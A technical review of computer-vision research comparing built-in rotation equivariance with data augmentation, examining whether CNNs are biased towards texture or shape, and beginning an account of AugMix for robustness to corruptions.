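$$F(x) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=0}^{3} f(R^k x)$$

If the input image is rotated by a quarter turn, the terms of the sum become f(Rx), f(R²x), f(R³x) and f(R⁴x). Four quarter turns restore the original image, so the last term is f(x). These are the same four terms in a different order, so F(Rx) = F(x). The argument doesn't depend on the weights or on the image, so it holds for an untrained network and for pictures unlike any in the training set.

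Augmentation with quarter turns leaves f as it is and minimises the average loss over the rotated copies of each training image:

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=0}^{3} \ell\big(f(R^k x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

This loss is small when f labels every rotated copy of every training image correctly. It has no term for other images, so f may still label a new image differently after rotation.

The usual classification loss is convex in the network's outputs, so by Jensen's inequality the loss of the averaged output F is never greater than the average loss of the four separate outputs. Averaging an augmented network's outputs at test time makes it exactly invariant, and cannot raise the average loss on a test set that contains all four rotations of every image.

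Averaging a network's scores over the four angles can raise or lower its accuracy. Suppose a positive score means a correct label. If the scores are 3, 1, −1 and 1, the original network is wrong at one angle, but the average is 1, so the averaged network is right at all four. If the scores are 1, 1, 1 and −5, the original network is again wrong at one angle, but the average is −0.5, so the averaged network is wrong at all four.

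A classifier that is exactly invariant to a group of rotations has the same accuracy at every angle in the group, whether that accuracy is high or low. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) proves the corresponding result for world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change. In one experiment with 3D objects, the equivariant model had the same error in every orientation, but that error was still about 0.43 on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. An ordinary model trained on a narrow range of orientations had 17.2 times as much error on the worst unseen orientation as on the ones it had seen. When Wang trained ordinary models with augmentation over the whole group, this ratio was between 1.06 and 1.46.

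### Why computation at test time matters

Adly's ring task shows how much averaging at test time can matter. Adly looked for the smallest training set that let at least three of five runs reach 80% accuracy. The table gives the results of a replication with up to 3,200 training points. The number of rotations is the size of the task's symmetry group.

| Rotations | No symmetry | Built-in averaging | Augmented, one pass at test time | Augmented, averaged at test time |
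|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 3,200 | 50 |
| 4 | 200 | 50 | never reached | 50 |
| 6 | 800 | 100 | never reached | 100 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 800 | never reached | 800 |
| 12 | 3,200 | 1,600 | never reached | 1,600 |

Augmenting only during training works much worse than building rotation into the model. It also works much worse than no augmentation, which is odd because the task's symmetry is exact. Adly suggests that the small network could not learn the invariance. A simpler explanation is that Adly's augmented network averages its outputs over the rotated copies before computing the loss, whereas ordinary augmentation computes a loss for each copy. Training therefore rewarded a correct average even if the individual outputs were wrong, but the one-pass test used an individual output.

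This also explains why test-time averaging closes the gap completely. With averaging, an augmented network and a built-in one that start from the same weights perform the same computation in training and in testing, and their accuracy curves were identical to the last bit in all 245 matched runs. The experiment is good evidence that the test procedure can determine the result of such a comparison, but weak evidence about ordinary augmentation, which trains each output to be right on its own.

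Averaging over n rotations takes n passes through the network per test image. Averaging several predictions often improves accuracy even when no symmetry is involved, because some of their errors cancel. Comparing a network that gets four passes with another that gets one therefore mixes the benefit of the symmetry with the benefit of the extra computation. Adly estimates that the extra computation roughly cancels out in training, where the built-in model needs n times the computation per example but about 1/n as many examples. There is no similar saving at test time.

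Adly also notes that the equivalence holds only for networks that average at the end. A network with equivariant layers combines features from different orientations before the output, and averaging the final outputs of an ordinary network cannot reproduce that.

### Photographs tested at four angles

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks*, tested both remedies on rotated photographs. Unlike a CNN or a transformer, their baseline, VMamba, reads the patches of an image as sequences along four scanning paths and carries a running state from patch to patch. Rotating the image changes the order of the patches. They built an equivariant version, EQ-VMamba, whose paths and features permute under quarter turns and whose last layer averages over the four orientations.

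They trained both networks from scratch on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and 130,000 training images. The standard recipe ran for 300 epochs and included Mixup and CutMix. They then varied the range of random rotations in training from none to the full circle and tested each network at the four angles.

| Rotation in training | VMamba, upright | VMamba, 90° | VMamba, 180° | VMamba, 270° | EQ-VMamba, all four angles |
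|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.96% | 76.44% | 74.86% | 76.84% | 88.54% |
| Up to 30° either way | 87.80% | 77.82% | 75.72% | 76.96% | 88.58% |
| Up to 120° either way | 86.52% | 84.20% | 79.12% | 83.28% | 88.44% |
| Up to 180° either way | 86.50% | 85.34% | 85.18% | 85.00% | 88.48% |

Without rotated training images, VMamba's accuracy falls 11 to 13 points when the photograph is rotated. Training with rotations of up to 30° barely helps. Training with rotations of up to 120° in either direction covers 90° and 270° but not 180°, where accuracy stays about 4 to 5 points lower. By contrast, Gunasekar's CNNs stayed robust to shifts twice as large as those in their training crops. VMamba has no built-in structure for rotation to help it extrapolate, and it is mostly robust only to angles within its training range.

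Training VMamba on images rotated through the full circle removes most of the accuracy loss on rotated images. Accuracy then varies by only 1.5 points across the four angles, from 85.00% to 86.50%, but accuracy on upright images drops by 1.46 points. EQ-VMamba avoids this drop, and even without any rotated training images it beats the best augmented VMamba by about 3 points at each of the three rotated positions.

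EQ-VMamba's lead on upright images is less certain. The test set has only 5,000 images, so each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point. When training includes no rotation, the lead is 0.58 points. The gaps on rotated images are several times larger.

EQ-VMamba has a third of VMamba's parameters and uses about as many arithmetic operations per image, though it runs about 1.2 times slower. The comparison is fair to augmentation in terms of computation, since neither network gets extra passes. However, it omits a natural fourth condition, an augmented VMamba that averages its outputs over four rotations at test time.

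The nearest substitute in the study is a VMamba that averages over the four rotations in both training and testing. Zhao and colleagues halved its width to keep total computation the same, and it reached 84.50%, against 88.58% for EQ-VMamba. A wider version with as many parameters as EQ-VMamba reached 85.46% while using nearly 40% more computation. Among larger models, the two averaging versions reached 86.12% and 87.66%, against 88.70% for EQ-VMamba. With computation held equal, equivariant layers were clearly the better way to get exact invariance. The result does not show how well a full-width augmented VMamba would do when a user can run four passes.

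Zhao and colleagues also rotated the test images in steps of 15°. EQ-VMamba was more robust than VMamba across the full 360°, although its equivariance is guaranteed only for multiples of 90°.

Luu and colleagues got a similar result with spiking networks, in which units send brief pulses instead of continuous values. They compared networks on five small-image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, using two symmetry groups, quarter turns alone and quarter turns with mirror images. They scored each network on the original test images and all their transformed copies. In nine of the ten comparisons, an equivariant network trained without rotations beat an ordinary spiking network trained with them. Networks without built-in symmetry lost up to 72 points.

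### Photographs tested upright

In the largest recent comparison, from November 2026, Hölzl and colleagues trained ConvNeXt and its quarter-turn equivariant version on nine datasets, with three random seeds each. The datasets contain about 3,300 to 262,000 images and range from pets, aircraft and food to microscope slides. Most of the images are ordinary upright photographs, so the comparison measures how efficiently a network learns from limited data more than how well it handles rotated images.

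They passed the equivariant features to the final classifier in two ways. One keeps the four orientations separate, so the classifier can give each its own weights. The other converts them to a power spectrum, which stays the same when the four orientations change places, so the label is exactly invariant. The accuracies below are averages over the nine datasets for networks trained from scratch.

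| Network | Accuracy on upright images | Labels unchanged by quarter turns |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 57.26% | 66% |
| ConvNeXt with quarter-turn augmentation | 49.55% | 90% |
| Equivariant, orientation kept | 67.52% | 69% |
| Equivariant, orientation removed | 62.55% | 100%, by construction |

The equivariant network that keeps orientation is 10.26 points more accurate than the plain ConvNeXt, with a gain for every dataset and seed. Rotation augmentation lowers the plain network's accuracy by 7.71 points. The equivariant network is the most accurate, but it is hardly more stable under rotation than the plain one because its classifier weights the four orientations differently. The augmented network is much more stable than either, though the labels it keeps under rotation can still be wrong. The ranking of these networks therefore depends on whether the user needs robustness to rotation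 or accuracy on a small set of upright photographs.

Augmentation is at a disadvantage on upright test images. With random quarter turns, only about a quarter of the training images are upright, and the test never uses the other orientations. Accuracy fell by 14.9 points on Office-Home, one of the smaller datasets, but by no more than about 1 point on each of the three largest. Zhao and colleagues' drop of 1.46 points with 130,000 images fits this pattern. Milder rotations of up to 30° lowered the plain ConvNeXt's accuracy by 1.97 points on average.

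The equivariant network may also have benefited from having about a sixth as many parameters, which can be an advantage on a few thousand images. Hölzl and colleagues argue against this explanation because the two equivariant versions are the same size and still differ by 4.97 points. However, when they repeated the comparison with a much smaller ConvNeXt, the gain fell from 11.84 points to 4.80. They take this as a sign that larger equivariant networks would gain even more, but it would also fit the idea that the full-sized plain network was too big for the data.

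The runs from scratch used random crops and flips, and Hölzl and colleagues list RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix only for pretraining on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the plain network reached 68.07% and the equivariant one 75.67%. Gunasekar's ordinary ResNet-18 had reached 74.56% with heavy augmentation and much longer training. The experiment shows that built-in symmetry works better than rotation augmentation on small datasets of upright images, but it doesn't show how much of the gain a plain network could get from other kinds of augmentation.

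### Where the gain disappears

The break-even figure of about 267,000 training images comes from a line that Hölzl and colleagues fitted to the gain in accuracy, with N for the number of training images:

$$\Delta = 52.74 - 9.72\,\log_{10} N$$

On the fitted line, the gain falls by 9.72 points with each tenfold increase in data and reaches zero just beyond the largest dataset, a collection of microscope slides called PCam. The line predicts almost no gain on PCam, and the measured gain was 1.85 points.

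The points scatter widely around the line. Food-101, the second-largest dataset, still gained 9.5 points, while SUN397, a mid-sized collection of scenes, gained 2.7. The slope depends heavily on one aircraft dataset, where the gain was 27.87 points. Without it, the gain falls by 6.23 points per tenfold increase in dataset size instead of 9.72. A transformer pair gave a similar average gain of 10.54 points, but the decline with dataset size was not statistically significant over the nine datasets (p = 0.148). The break-even figure is a rough estimate for one architecture and one training recipe.

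An independent result in the study supports the direction of the trend. After pretraining on ImageNet, which is nearly five times the break-even size, the plain ConvNeXt was better on all nine datasets, by 2.84 points on average. Enough data can therefore replace this prior on upright images, but these results do not establish that it can do so on rotated ones.

Hölzl and colleagues also tested networks trained from scratch on images from other sources.

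| Trained on | Tested on | Lead on the original dataset | Lead after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | Tsinghua Dogs, photographs of dogs from another collection | 15.2 points | 15.26 points |
| PCam | Camelyon17, slides from other hospitals | 1.8 points | 2.25 points |
| SUN397 | Places365, another collection of scenes | 2.7 points | 1.49 points |

The equivariant network stays ahead in all three tests, but its lead is about the same as before the shift. Its higher accuracy carries over to new sources, with little sign of added robustness. In a fourth test, on ImageNetV2, the plain network led by 4.45 points after training on ImageNet. Hölzl and colleagues report no results for the augmented network in any of the four tests, so the tests don't show which of the two remedies works better under natural shifts.

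### When the symmetry is wrong for the task

A 6 turned upside down looks much like a 9. A network that is exactly invariant to half turns must give a shape and its upside-down copy the same label, and augmentation with half turns puts nearly identical shapes into the training set under two labels. Handwritten 6s and 9s are rarely exact rotations of each other, so a network still has some small differences to learn from.

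*General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (2019) reports that building in quarter turns cut the error on randomly rotated digits from 2.48% to 1.02% but raised it on upright digits from 0.82% to 0.99%. Building in rotations by thirds of a circle, which never turn a digit upside down, gave an error of 0.80% on upright digits. Every larger group of rotations tested with the same design contained the half turn and gave an error between 0.84% and 0.99%. These differences are small, but they are consistent with confusion between 6 and 9 causing part of the increase in error on upright digits.

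A wrong angle did much more harm on Adly's task. With a true symmetry of six rotations, the correct model needed 100 training points, a network without symmetry needed 800, and a network that averaged over six misaligned rotations needed 3,200.

The problem is usually milder in photographs, where orientation helps identify the label but is not the only difference between two classes. On SUN397, Hölzl and colleagues' exactly invariant network scored 27.72%, below the plain network's 35.79%. Scenes have a characteristic top and bottom, which the invariant network could not use. The equivariant network that kept its orientations apart scored 38.53%. To check that its classifier used orientation, they replaced the classifier's four sets of weights with their average, and accuracy fell by 9.19 points over the nine datasets. An architecture can thus share filters across orientations without making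 the final label independent of orientation, but it then gives up the guarantee on rotated images.

The evidence is mixed on whether built-in rotation helps most, as one might expect, where orientation carries no information, as in satellite or microscope images. Zhao and colleagues found larger gains on aerial and medical images than on ordinary photographs when the task was to label every pixel. However, they started the networks for photographs from pretrained weights and trained the others from scratch, which could also explain the difference. Hölzl and colleagues found no relation between a dataset's rotational symmetry and the gain from built-in rotation. PCam, their most symmetric dataset, had the smallest gain, but it was also the largest.

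Building a symmetry into a network may make it more sensitive to other changes, even when the symmetry suits the task. In *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2027) compared ten networks that classify 3D point clouds, sets of points measured on an object's surface. Networks with built-in rotation invariance had almost perfectly stable features under rotation, but in four of five datasets their features were among the least stable when noise displaced the points. The researchers then retrained all ten networks on rotated, noisy and partly hidden copies, with an added loss that penalized features for changing between copies. After this, the best standard network and the best rotation-invariant one scored within 2.5 points of each other on a separate set of corruptions. Many of the invariant designs measure angles and distances from local reference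 directions, which noise disturbs. Image networks with rotated filters work differently, so they may not have the same weakness.

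## Texture, shape and where the preference comes from

A pencil sketch of a cat keeps the outline but has no fur, and a painting replaces the fur with brushstrokes, so a classifier that recognises cats by their fur should fail on both. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that ordinary CNNs rely mainly on such surface patterns, and that training them to use shape makes them more robust. The reliance on texture could come from the training images or from convolution itself, which first processes small patches of the image.

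### Cue-conflict images

Geirhos and colleagues built their test with style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one picture so that its local patterns match those of another. One picture showed an object on a white background and the other showed a texture. Combining a cat with elephant skin, for example, produced an image with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They used 160 objects and 48 textures from 16 categories, and kept only source pictures that four standard CNNs all classified correctly. This gave 1,200 cue-conflict images, in which shape and texture belong to different categories.

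An answer can match the shape, the texture or neither. The shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match one of the two:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

People who saw each image briefly had a shape bias of 95.9%. Among the CNNs, it was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

One likely reason is that texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, modified ResNet-50s whose features each depend on only a small window of the image. With windows of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to contain an outline, a BagNet had the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. They also created Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces each photograph's texture with that of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicates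 the label. When trained and tested on these images, the same BagNet reached 10.0% on the same measure and an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%.

Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised the ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The training images came from a different style-transfer algorithm than the test images, so the increase could not have come just from the network learning one algorithm's quirks. The effect on robustness depended on how training combined the stylized images with ordinary ones.

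| ResNet-50 trained on | Clean accuracy | mCE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both together, then ImageNet alone | 76.7% | 73.8 |

The network trained on stylized images alone has the 81% shape bias, but its mCE is no better than the standard network's. Its clean accuracy is 16 points lower and it makes about as many errors on corrupted images, so corruption reduces its accuracy less. Joint training lowered the error on 13 of the 15 corruptions, although neither dataset deliberately includes any of them. The jointly trained network also had more training, because it started from a network already trained on ImageNet.

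Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the texture bias comes from ImageNet and not from the network's design. Their experiment shows that a CNN can learn to use shape when texture doesn't predict the label. But convolution might still make a network favour texture when both cues predict the label, as they do in ordinary photographs.

### Whether convolution favours texture

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) first tested whether shape is harder for CNNs to learn than texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the correct label, and compared how much data and training each task needed. In their best-controlled test, each image showed a large letter (the shape) made of small copies of another letter (the texture), so the two cues differed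 only in scale. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with less data and fewer epochs. Letters are much simpler than photographed objects, but the result is evidence against CNNs having a general difficulty learning shape.

Convolution also did not seem to matter much. Hermann and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with a version that replaces every convolution with attention over a 7-by-7 neighbourhood. The shape bias was 23.2% with convolution and 20.2% with attention. This makes it unlikely that fixed filters cause the texture bias, but locality could still be a cause, because the attention windows were small too.

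Augmentation had much larger effects, and the most common kind increased texture bias. The random crops in ImageNet recipes usually cover 8% to 100% of the picture, and a small crop of a dog may contain only fur. Hermann and colleagues trained four architectures with random crops and measured a shape bias of 11.2% for VGG-16, 19.5% for ResNet-50, 23.1% for Inception-ResNet v2 and 28.2% for AlexNet. Training with centre crops instead raised every network's shape bias, by 4.6 to 9.3 points, but lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 to 9.3 points.

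They then added augmentations to ResNet-50's training one at a time, keeping the earlier ones at each step.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-Sketch | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% | 9.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% | 11.1% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% | 12.6% |
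| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| + augmentation applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% | 15.1% |
| + 270 epochs instead of 90 | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% | 14.9% |

Over the whole sequence, shape bias rises by 42.7 points, while it differs by at most 17 points among the four architectures trained with random crops. None of the training images had artistic styles. Accuracy rises by 8.1 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 7.2 on Stylized-ImageNet, but clean accuracy falls by 5.5 points.

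However, OOD accuracy does not rise in proportion to shape bias. Colour distortion, blur and noise add 16.6 points of shape bias and 7.4 points of accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, and lower clean accuracy by only 0.7 points. The last three steps add another 26.1 points of shape bias but only 0.7 points on ImageNet-Sketch, and they lower clean accuracy by 4.8 points, so it makes sense to leave them out when training a classifier for sketches.

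Augmentation can also explain increases in shape bias that seem to come from training without labels. SimCLR, which trains a network without labels by matching differently altered copies of the same image, gave a ResNet-50 a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary supervised training. But when Hermann and colleagues trained a network with labels and SimCLR's augmentations, its shape bias was 40.4%.

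The comparison between augmentation and architecture is somewhat unfair to architecture, because Hermann and colleagues chose the augmentations that reduced texture bias, whereas the designers of the four networks were aiming for accuracy. An architecture built to suppress texture can also have a large effect. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026), an extra branch penalises a ResNet-50 for extracting local texture, which cuts its texture bias from 55.11% to 29.73% and its clean accuracy by only 0.90 points. The branch works through a training penalty, so the method is partly a change to training as well.

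A network with a low shape bias can still have a lot of information about shape in its late features that its final layers don't use. Hermann and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet and fitted linear classifiers to their late features. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, these classifiers identified the shape of a cue-conflict image with 77.9% accuracy and its texture with 65.6%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% and 80.9%.

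### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) reject the cue-conflict test itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, for three reasons. Style transfer carries over more than texture, so an image with the "texture" of a chair may also contain the chair's colours and recognisable pieces of it. The texture fills the background as well as the object, which gives a CNN that pools evidence from the whole image more evidence for the texture category. Finally, the human participants answered by clicking on icons of object silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

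They also argue that a preference between two conflicting cues does not show how much a network depends on either. They therefore removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in 16 categories and measured the share of the original accuracy that remained. They cut each image into tiles and shuffled them, using 9 tiles to disrupt global shape and 36 to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly spares edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, with category names instead of icons.

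| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| ConvMixer | 92.0% | 43.7% | 81.5% | 89.1% |
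| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |

The standard ResNet-50 keeps most of its accuracy without fine texture but loses nearly three quarters of it when the tiles are small. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, and that cue-conflict images had made this reliance look like a texture bias.

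The two ResNet-50s provide the clearest evidence about the cause. They have the same architecture, but the modern training recipe raises the accuracy kept on small tiles from 28% to 62%. Switching to ConvNeXtV2, a much newer CNN, adds only 3 more points, and the vision transformer falls between the two. Most of the standard ResNet-50's weakness therefore comes from how it was trained. Regularization, augmentation and training length all changed together, so we can't tell which of them helped. Burgert and colleagues also warn that some augmentations resemble the test. Cutout, for example, blanks out a square of the image, so a network trained with it may simply be used to abrupt square edges.

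EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 do as poorly on small tiles as the standard ResNet-50, and ConvMixer does only somewhat better. Burgert and colleagues suggest that architecture or limited capacity may still matter for these networks. Limited capacity could explain MobileNetV3's result, since it has 5.4 million parameters, but EfficientNet has 30 million, more than the ResNet-50. All three were ready-made models whose training recipes were not matched to the ResNet's, so the cause remains unclear.

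High accuracy on shuffled tiles could also come from relying on texture, which shuffling leaves intact. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) use the test this way in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* On images cut into 16 tiles, their network trained with edge maps kept 28% of its accuracy, while one trained only on photographs kept 42%. They take this as a sign that the network trained with edge maps uses more shape. By that reasoning, the modern ResNet-50 might have improved by using texture better. But it also lost less accuracy than the standard one when the filter reduced texture, so it seems to depend less on any single cue.

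The finding that CNNs rely more on local shape than on texture is less secure, because the test appears to have suppressed shape more strongly than texture. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, a filter nearly identical to the one in the test left 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left only 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on both cues would therefore perform worse after the shuffling than after the filtering.

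A different choice of treatments reverses the result. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, remove texture by spreading colour along edges thousands of times, which leaves smooth patches with clear borders. To remove shape, they divide the image into 32 irregular cells and fill each with a random piece of the same picture. A ResNet-101, a deeper relative of the ResNet-50, correctly classified 32.6% of the images without texture and 84.8% without shape. Whether a CNN relies more on shape or texture therefore depends on how much of each is removed.

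Burgert and colleagues avoid much of this problem when comparing kinds of images, because they applied the same treatments to all of them. They trained ResNet-50s with only random crops and flips on everyday photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images. Reducing texture did the most damage on the satellite and aerial images, where classes such as fields and residential areas look like textures. Removing colour did the most damage on the medical images, and shuffling tiles did the most on the everyday photographs. So the same architecture learned to depend on different cues in different data. The form of supervision may matter too. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language guidance to training shifts networks from texture towards shape.

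### Whether the shape-bias score can be trusted

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested how well people recognise the two cues in cue-conflict images. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when people agree as often as expected by chance. Agreement was 0.73 on the shape but only 0.29 on the texture. If people cannot agree on what the texture is, a network's failure to name it is weak evidence about which cue the network prefers.

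The shape-bias score doesn't reflect how often a network names either the shape or the texture. A network that names the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. A rising score may therefore mean only that the network has become worse at naming the texture. The usual procedure also maps some of a network's 1,000 possible labels onto a few categories and ignores the rest. A network whose first choice is "rabbit" and second choice is "cat" gets credit for "cat" if "rabbit" is not in one of those categories. With all labels allowed, standard CNNs named the shape in only 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%.

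These faults may help explain a contradiction in earlier results. Hermann and colleagues compared 16 architectures trained with the same settings and found that the more accurate ones had a higher shape bias. Yet in their experiments with augmentation, ResNet-50's accuracy fell as its shape bias rose. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, found the same decline across 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. Kim and colleagues used cue-conflict images and reproduced the first trend by varying the architecture and the second by varying the training.

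Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture in separate images, 6,000 in total. It scores each cue by where the correct label ranks among all the network's labels:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

N is the number of images and r_i is the rank of the correct label for image i. An image counts 1 if its correct label ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second and 1/100 if it ranks hundredth. Shape preference is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the shape and texture sensitivities. More accurate networks had a stronger shape preference by this measure, both when the architecture varied and when the training did. Across 32 ResNet-50s, the more accurate ones were also more sensitive to shape and more sensitive to texture. The baseline ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

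REFINED-BIAS tests recognition more clearly, but it does not measure quite the same thing. Its shape images come from classes such as clocks and hourglasses, and its texture images from classes such as strawberries and brain coral. The network never has to choose between the two cues in a single image, so a preference for shape may mean only that it recognizes hourglasses better than coral. Kim and colleagues also validated the benchmark partly by checking that training methods had the effects they expected, so it is less convincing as independent evidence about those methods.

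The older cue-conflict score still separates very different models reasonably well. Heinert and colleagues used their own two sets of altered images to calculate shape bias for 43 classifiers, including CNNs, transformers and models trained on images with text. Their ranking agreed closely with the cue-conflict ranking (rank correlation 0.905). Small differences in score between versions of a single architecture are harder to trust.

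The main result from Hermann and colleagues appears in the separate shape and texture rates as well as in the ratio. Over their sequence of augmentations, the share of cue-conflict images that ResNet-50 classified by shape rose from 11.7% to 38.3%, while the share it classified by texture fell from 48.4% to 23.3%.

### From shape bias to robustness

Geirhos and colleagues plausibly argued that shape should help because noise, rain and snow easily disturb local texture, while an object's outline survives. But their stylized training both made the network use shape more and exposed it to a much greater variety of images, which could improve robustness by itself.

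Mummadi and colleagues separated the two explanations by training with edge maps, black-and-white drawings of the edges in each photograph. These maps convey shape with almost no texture and without the variety that painting styles add. They trained ResNet-18s on 20 ImageNet classes, first on altered images and then on altered images and photographs together. All the networks had a clean accuracy of about 87%, so differences in it cannot explain the results below. They measured shape bias from the networks' answers to 100 cue-conflict images.

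| Altered training images | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Shape bias | Accuracy under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

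Training on edge maps quadruples the number of shape answers but lowers accuracy under corruption by 2.7 points. The network that does best under corruption has the lowest shape bias of the five trained on altered images. Mummadi and colleagues focus on the number of shape answers, which is higher for the network trained on edge maps than for the one trained on stylized photographs. Shape bias, which is a ratio, ranks those two networks in the opposite order, but neither measure predicts robustness.

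All four networks trained with style transfer beat the two trained without it. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylization works as a strong augmentation and that the higher shape bias is a byproduct. Styles taken from other photographs in the dataset worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

Another experiment, by Mummadi and colleagues, suggests why such augmentation can work without teaching the network new features. They took a network trained only on photographs and adjusted only the parameters that scale and shift its normalized features, using images with the test corruption. Accuracy under Gaussian blur rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. Training on the test corruption does not give a fair measure of robustness, but the result shows that the network already had useful features for blurred images and that these were weighted too little.

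Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, tested the link across a much wider range of augmentations. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with each of 39 augmentations, including changes of brightness, weather effects, distortions and hidden regions, and measured accuracy on 17 shifted test sets. Five of these sets change the style of the image, for example to a sketch or a silhouette, and the other twelve degrade it with noise, blur and similar effects.

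As shape bias increased, accuracy usually rose on the five style sets and fell on the noise sets. Part of the gain on the style sets comes from the test itself, because one of them is the cue-conflict set, which is also used to measure shape bias. The noise sets have no such overlap, and the drop in accuracy on them goes against the hypothesis.

Some augmentations improved clean and OOD accuracy together. Moving the image sideways raised accuracy from 89.06% to 92.18% on clean images, from 42.99% to 46.80% on the noise sets and from 28.92% to 33.19% on the style sets. Others hurt performance, such as wavy distortions, which lowered average OOD accuracy by 3.5 points. Each augmented training set was twice as large as the original, so the augmented networks processed twice as many images over the same 40 epochs. This extra training could account for some of the improvement over the baseline,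 but it would not explain why some augmentations helped and others hurt.

Gavrikov and Keuper reached a similar conclusion with full ImageNet. Among networks not trained on adversarially perturbed images, they found a moderate correlation between shape bias and accuracy on one group of test sets (sketches, renditions and stylized photographs), but no such correlation for another group (corrupted images and ImageNet-A). Among networks trained on adversarial images, accuracy on sketches and renditions instead peaked at a shape bias of about 50%. All 48 networks were ResNet-50s, so differences in architecture could not have produced or hidden these relations.

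Robustness and shape bias can still rise together during training. *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) followed one model over 65 epochs of training on images and captions. Its texture bias and its sensitivity to noise both declined after the early epochs, with a correlation of 0.62. Many other things change over the same epochs, so this correlation is weak evidence that one decline caused the other.

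How well a network copes when texture or shape is removed may matter more for robustness than which of the two it prefers. Heinert and colleagues averaged each network's accuracy on images without texture and images without shape, then divided by its accuracy on the originals. Across their 43 classifiers, this figure had a rank correlation of 0.951 with robustness to noise, blur, contrast changes and similar corruptions, compared with 0.793 for the cue-conflict shape bias. Some of that advantage is expected, because removing texture degrades a photograph, as those corruptions do. Accuracy on the images without texture alone had a correlation of 0.887.

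## Noise, blur and weather corruptions

Data augmentation has produced its best results on photographs degraded by noise, blur, weather or compression, but how much it outperforms built-in filters depends on the baseline and on which corruptions the test includes.

### How AugMix works

A network trained on one kind of blur may still fail on another, because it tends to memorise the particular distortion. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by applying a large variety of mild, random alterations to every training image.

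For each image, AugMix builds three chains of operations. A chain applies one to three operations in a row, such as rotating the image, shifting it sideways or reducing its number of colour levels, with a random choice of strength. AugMix then blends the three results pixel by pixel, using random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1, and blends the outcome with the original image x:

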